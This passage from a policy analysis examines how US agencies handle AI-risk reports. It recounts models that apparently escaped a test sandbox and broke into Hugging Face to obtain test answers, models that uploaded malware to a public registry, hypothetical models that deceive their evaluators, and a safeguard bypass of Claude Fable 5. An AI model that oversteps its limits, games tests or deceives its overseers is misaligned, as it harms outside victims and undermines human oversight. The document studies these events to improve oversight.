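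She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would start with biology. Companies would send it capability findings, suspicious patterns of use and worrying prompts and outputs, but not logs that identify users. Its staff would compare this material with secret intelligence, run classified tests of models, and write versions of their conclusions that people with lower clearances could read. Companies would help govern the center and get some protection from liability. Regulators and police could not use the information companies shared to punish them.

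This would fill a gap, because CAISI's agreements are mainly about testing models, not about who is misusing them. The separation between the centre and the police needs more thought, because if a company reports a customer who seems close to releasing a virus, somebody must be able to call the FBI within minutes. Hersman also discusses intelligence agencies and AI companies at length but says nothing about the health department, whose staff would have to turn a secret warning into advice for doctors. Many of the scientists best able to judge a finding are foreign citizens, whom she expects to be outside the cleared group.

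Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Hersman's proposal for a new centre. The main alternative, from CNAS, would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks. Hersman counts that proposal as support for better channels, and the two could work together. CAISI could take reports from anyone, including a university researcher without a clearance, and pass the few that need secret intelligence to the new centre. Hersman hoped the administration would create the centre within the 120 days that the June memorandum allowed for new partnerships with AI companies. That period ended on 3 October 2026, apparently without any public announcement of one.

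## Findings that cross several hazards or belong to no specialist agency

Hersman's centre would start with biology, where a finding has too many possible recipients. Other findings have no natural recipient, because no US agency specialises in models that deceive their testers, act outside their instructions or greatly speed up AI research. Such models may be dangerous even if they are useless for making a bomb or a virus. A general method of bypassing a model's safeguards, however, can concern every specialist agency at once.

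### When the danger is the model's own behaviour

Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions. The 2024 memorandum came close to making an agency responsible for such findings by putting CAISI's predecessor in charge of unclassified tests of autonomy, but it is no longer in force, and the June 2026 order doesn't cover those tests. A developer can still contact CAISI, but no public rule specifies what CAISI should do next.

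*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a new model speeds up a company's AI research tenfold, and tests suggest that it will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it. Some employees think this threatens national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the risk but rank it below China and deliberate misuse. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a government unit that could alert the president's security advisers, and a clearer division of duties among agencies.

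Even an agency that answered the hotline would find such a report hard to check. The agency can repeat a hacking test on its own computers, but the evidence that a model has sped up research is mostly in the company's records of how quickly its projects finish. The agency would also have no outside defender to warn, since only the developer can monitor the model more closely or stop using it for research.

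Deception differs from other hazards because it affects other agencies' tests. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a model can tell when scientists are evaluating it, so the scientists worry about relying on later results. If a real model did this, the NNSA couldn't be sure that a poor answer about weapon design was the model's best, and the NSA would have the same doubt about a failed attack. Neither agency is an authority on deceptive models, but both need to know about the deception before they trust their next test. A rule that sends each finding only to the agency responsible for its hazard would not inform them.

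### Whom the companies told about the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, in effect to steal the test's answers. Anthropic then searched its records and found three similar cases.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
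|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in OpenAI's test environment | OpenAI staff |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker | The public |
| By 20 July | Hugging Face reports the breach | The FBI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach with its own models | Hugging Face |
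| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first account | The public |
| 24 July | Anthropic finishes identifying its three cases | Anthropic staff |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and tries to reach the three affected organisations | The partner and two of the three |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | The public |

The FBI is the only government body in the table. Reuters reported that the victim, Hugging Face, called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face. OpenAI's later technical report describes work with the affected companies, a software supplier and outside experts, but its account of the response names no government agency. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) doesn't name one either. Either company may have told officials privately. OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington the following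 week, pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), so officials at least had a chance to ask him about the incident.

It is also unclear what the agencies did. When OpenAI disclosed the breach, the national cyber director's office, CISA and the NSA did not immediately answer reporters' questions, according to FBC News. Neither they nor the FBI seem to have published an account of their response since. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA advised companies to notify the government of such incidents, but following the advice is voluntary.

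State law did not fill the gap. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is probably because the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

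The companies also had trouble classifying the event. OpenAI admitted that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and said it would centralise its response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several early signs. A government that sorts reports by category could easily fail to act on such signs too.

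In one of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In another, the model stopped after working out that it had entered a real company's system. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. In July it considered the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agency that received the July description might have treated the cases as badly configured tests and never asked a specialist in model behaviour to review them.

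### A bypass that opens several subjects

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies ways of bypassing a model's safeguards by what they unlock. A minor bypass works only on requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a wide range of them.

Suppose a tester finds a universal bypass that works on nuclear, biological and cyber questions. Three specialist agencies each test their own subject. Each puts the chance of serious harm within a year at 5%, and each would ask the developer to withdraw the model at 10%, so none of them asks. But if the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to serious harm is:

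1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A single office that saw all three results would ask for the withdrawal. If the office isn't allowed to see the nuclear result, though, it can combine only the other two:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

That is just under the threshold, so the central office would also leave the model on the market. The numbers are invented, and real agencies can rarely estimate such risks so precisely. But in this example the NNSA could fix the problem without explaining anything about weapons. It could give the office its one figure or say that the nuclear risk isn't negligible, although even that may be sensitive.

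| | Three specialists, one subject each | One office without full clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that one bypass opens several subjects | Only if they compare results | At once |
| Judging whether the answers are correct | Each can in its own subject | Needs help, above all on nuclear answers |
| Likely advice to the developer | A separate filter for each subject | Fix the weakness they have in common |
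| Likely mistake | Each agency thinks the problem is minor | The office guesses about the part it can't see |

The developer can avoid some of this by dividing the report by secrecy instead of subject. It can often demonstrate a bypass on harmless questions that the safeguards block anyway, so the demonstration contains no weapon secrets. CAISI could receive the demonstration while the specialists receive the dangerous answers. The bypass method would still need careful protection, because anyone who obtained it could use it until the developer fixed the model.

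Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could find them. A general institute could probably judge the number of tasks and the ease of discovery by itself. For nuclear and biological questions, it would need a specialist to judge how much the answers add, because a bypass that unlocks fluent but wrong answers about bombs shouldn't get a high score.

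### How Amazon's report took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the government had to judge a real bypass of an AI model's safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to block the underlying model's hacking abilities. It offered that underlying model to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Amazon told Anthropic.

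According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the report reached the government almost by chance. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Treasury had become involved with these models because hackers might use them against banks. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). Neither account describes Amazon going first to CAISI or the NSA, the two agencies best able to test the claim.

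The next day, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, then telephoned at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access by about 10 p.m.

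The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to this. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also reported a source's claim that the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that nobody objected.

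Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official said the government ran its own tests, but did not say whether it finished them before sending the letter. CAISI and the NSA both judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Other offices, including the Treasury, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, joined the technical talks. One source told Axios that far more agencies were involved than anyone would expect for a single technical issue.

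Officials may have feared more than hacking. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on PBS that officials were worried that users could get around safeguards against cyber attacks, biological weapons and "other bad things" (Sy and Hudgins). Anthropic insisted that the bypass was narrow and concerned only cybersecurity. If the officials were right, a biological agency would probably have joined the talks, but the published accounts don't mention one.

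Anthropic's tests support its view. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders largely agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. An administration official replied that other models were not at Mythos's level. That is a reason to worry about Mythos, but it doesn't show that the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities.

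The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had been angry to learn that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list for Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China.

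*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public objection that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all leading developers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That is hard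 to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted Amazon's technique blocked.

### Why the Commerce Department had the power

The Treasury took Amazon's call and the NSA had the classified expertise, but Commerce administered the export controls. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality, not only those from the countries in that rule.

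The main legal doubt is whether answering a question counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but a Fable 5 user receives only text, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because Commerce's own rules don't treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

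Export-control powers also suit some dangers much better than others. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to sell, so banning foreign customers from using it would have done almost nothing. The government had taken a model away from the public over a bypass that weaker models could match. A month later, it made no comparable public response to a model that had broken into a company, and OpenAI locked down that model's weights itself.

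### Staff and expertise

In August, Gold reported for CNN in *'It feels like early COVID'* that CAISI has roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as its British counterpart. That month, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask about CAISI's lack of a permanent director.

The White House made CAISI's job harder by keeping it out of interagency meetings, according to Gold's sources. An office can't combine findings from several hazards if it is excluded from specialists' discussions of them. CAISI has also lost people who understand misaligned behaviour. Its former senior technical adviser, Paul Christiano, gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

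The specialist agencies also have staffing problems. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute often critical of the administration, reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the NSA's leadership was purged in 2025. There seems to be no public count of AI specialists at the NSA or the NNSA to compare with CAISI's 30. Experts in hacking or weapon design don't necessarily know why a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, and hiring more of them wouldn't solve that.

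Gold found that officials were still arguing in August over whether testing should go through the NSA or CAISI. CAISI's supporters said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

### The case for telling both, and what it costs

CAISI could take the first report, test the model's general behaviour, look for connections between hazards and talk to the developer, while specialist agencies judged the dangerous answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called CAISI "essential" for tests that only the government can do well, such as finding out whether a model might leak classified information. That test also needs a specialist who knows what is classified. In the Fable 5 case, CAISI and the NSA both examined Anthropic's changes, but only after the government had taken the model off the market.

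Two agencies usually take longer to answer than one. If each has an 80% chance of answering within a week, independently of the other, the developer has a 64% chance of getting both answers in that time. With five agencies, the chance of getting all the answers is 33%. Anthropic waited 18 days for Commerce to lift the controls while agency heads gradually approved its changes, although some of that time was spent improving the classifier. Agencies can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which of them must answer before the developer acts and which only need to be informed.

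Every extra copy of a report can also leak. Lutnick's letter was confidential, but Axios reported it the same evening and Bloomberg published the text four days later. The letter didn't explain the bypass, but a technical report might have. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, addresses part of this risk by exempting incident reports from public-records requests and directing state officials to consider cybersecurity and national security before passing them on, including to the federal government. A developer could reduce the risk further by sending the second agency a short notice and letting it ask for the rest.

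Conflicting instructions are harder to avoid, because the agencies have different aims. An agency worried about attackers may ask for stricter filters, while CISA is supposed to help hospitals and local utilities use the same models for defence. The classifier that satisfied the government in June also more often blocked ordinary debugging, which defenders need. There is no public rule for which agency's instructions take priority. In June the president settled the conflict by directing Lutnick to act, but he can't do that for every bypass.

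Developers may also become more reluctant to report findings if one agency can act against them using what another has learned. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June directive could make AI companies less open with the government. Anthropic instead promised officials earlier access to its models and quick notice of serious bypasses. It had little choice, since Commerce cited these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).
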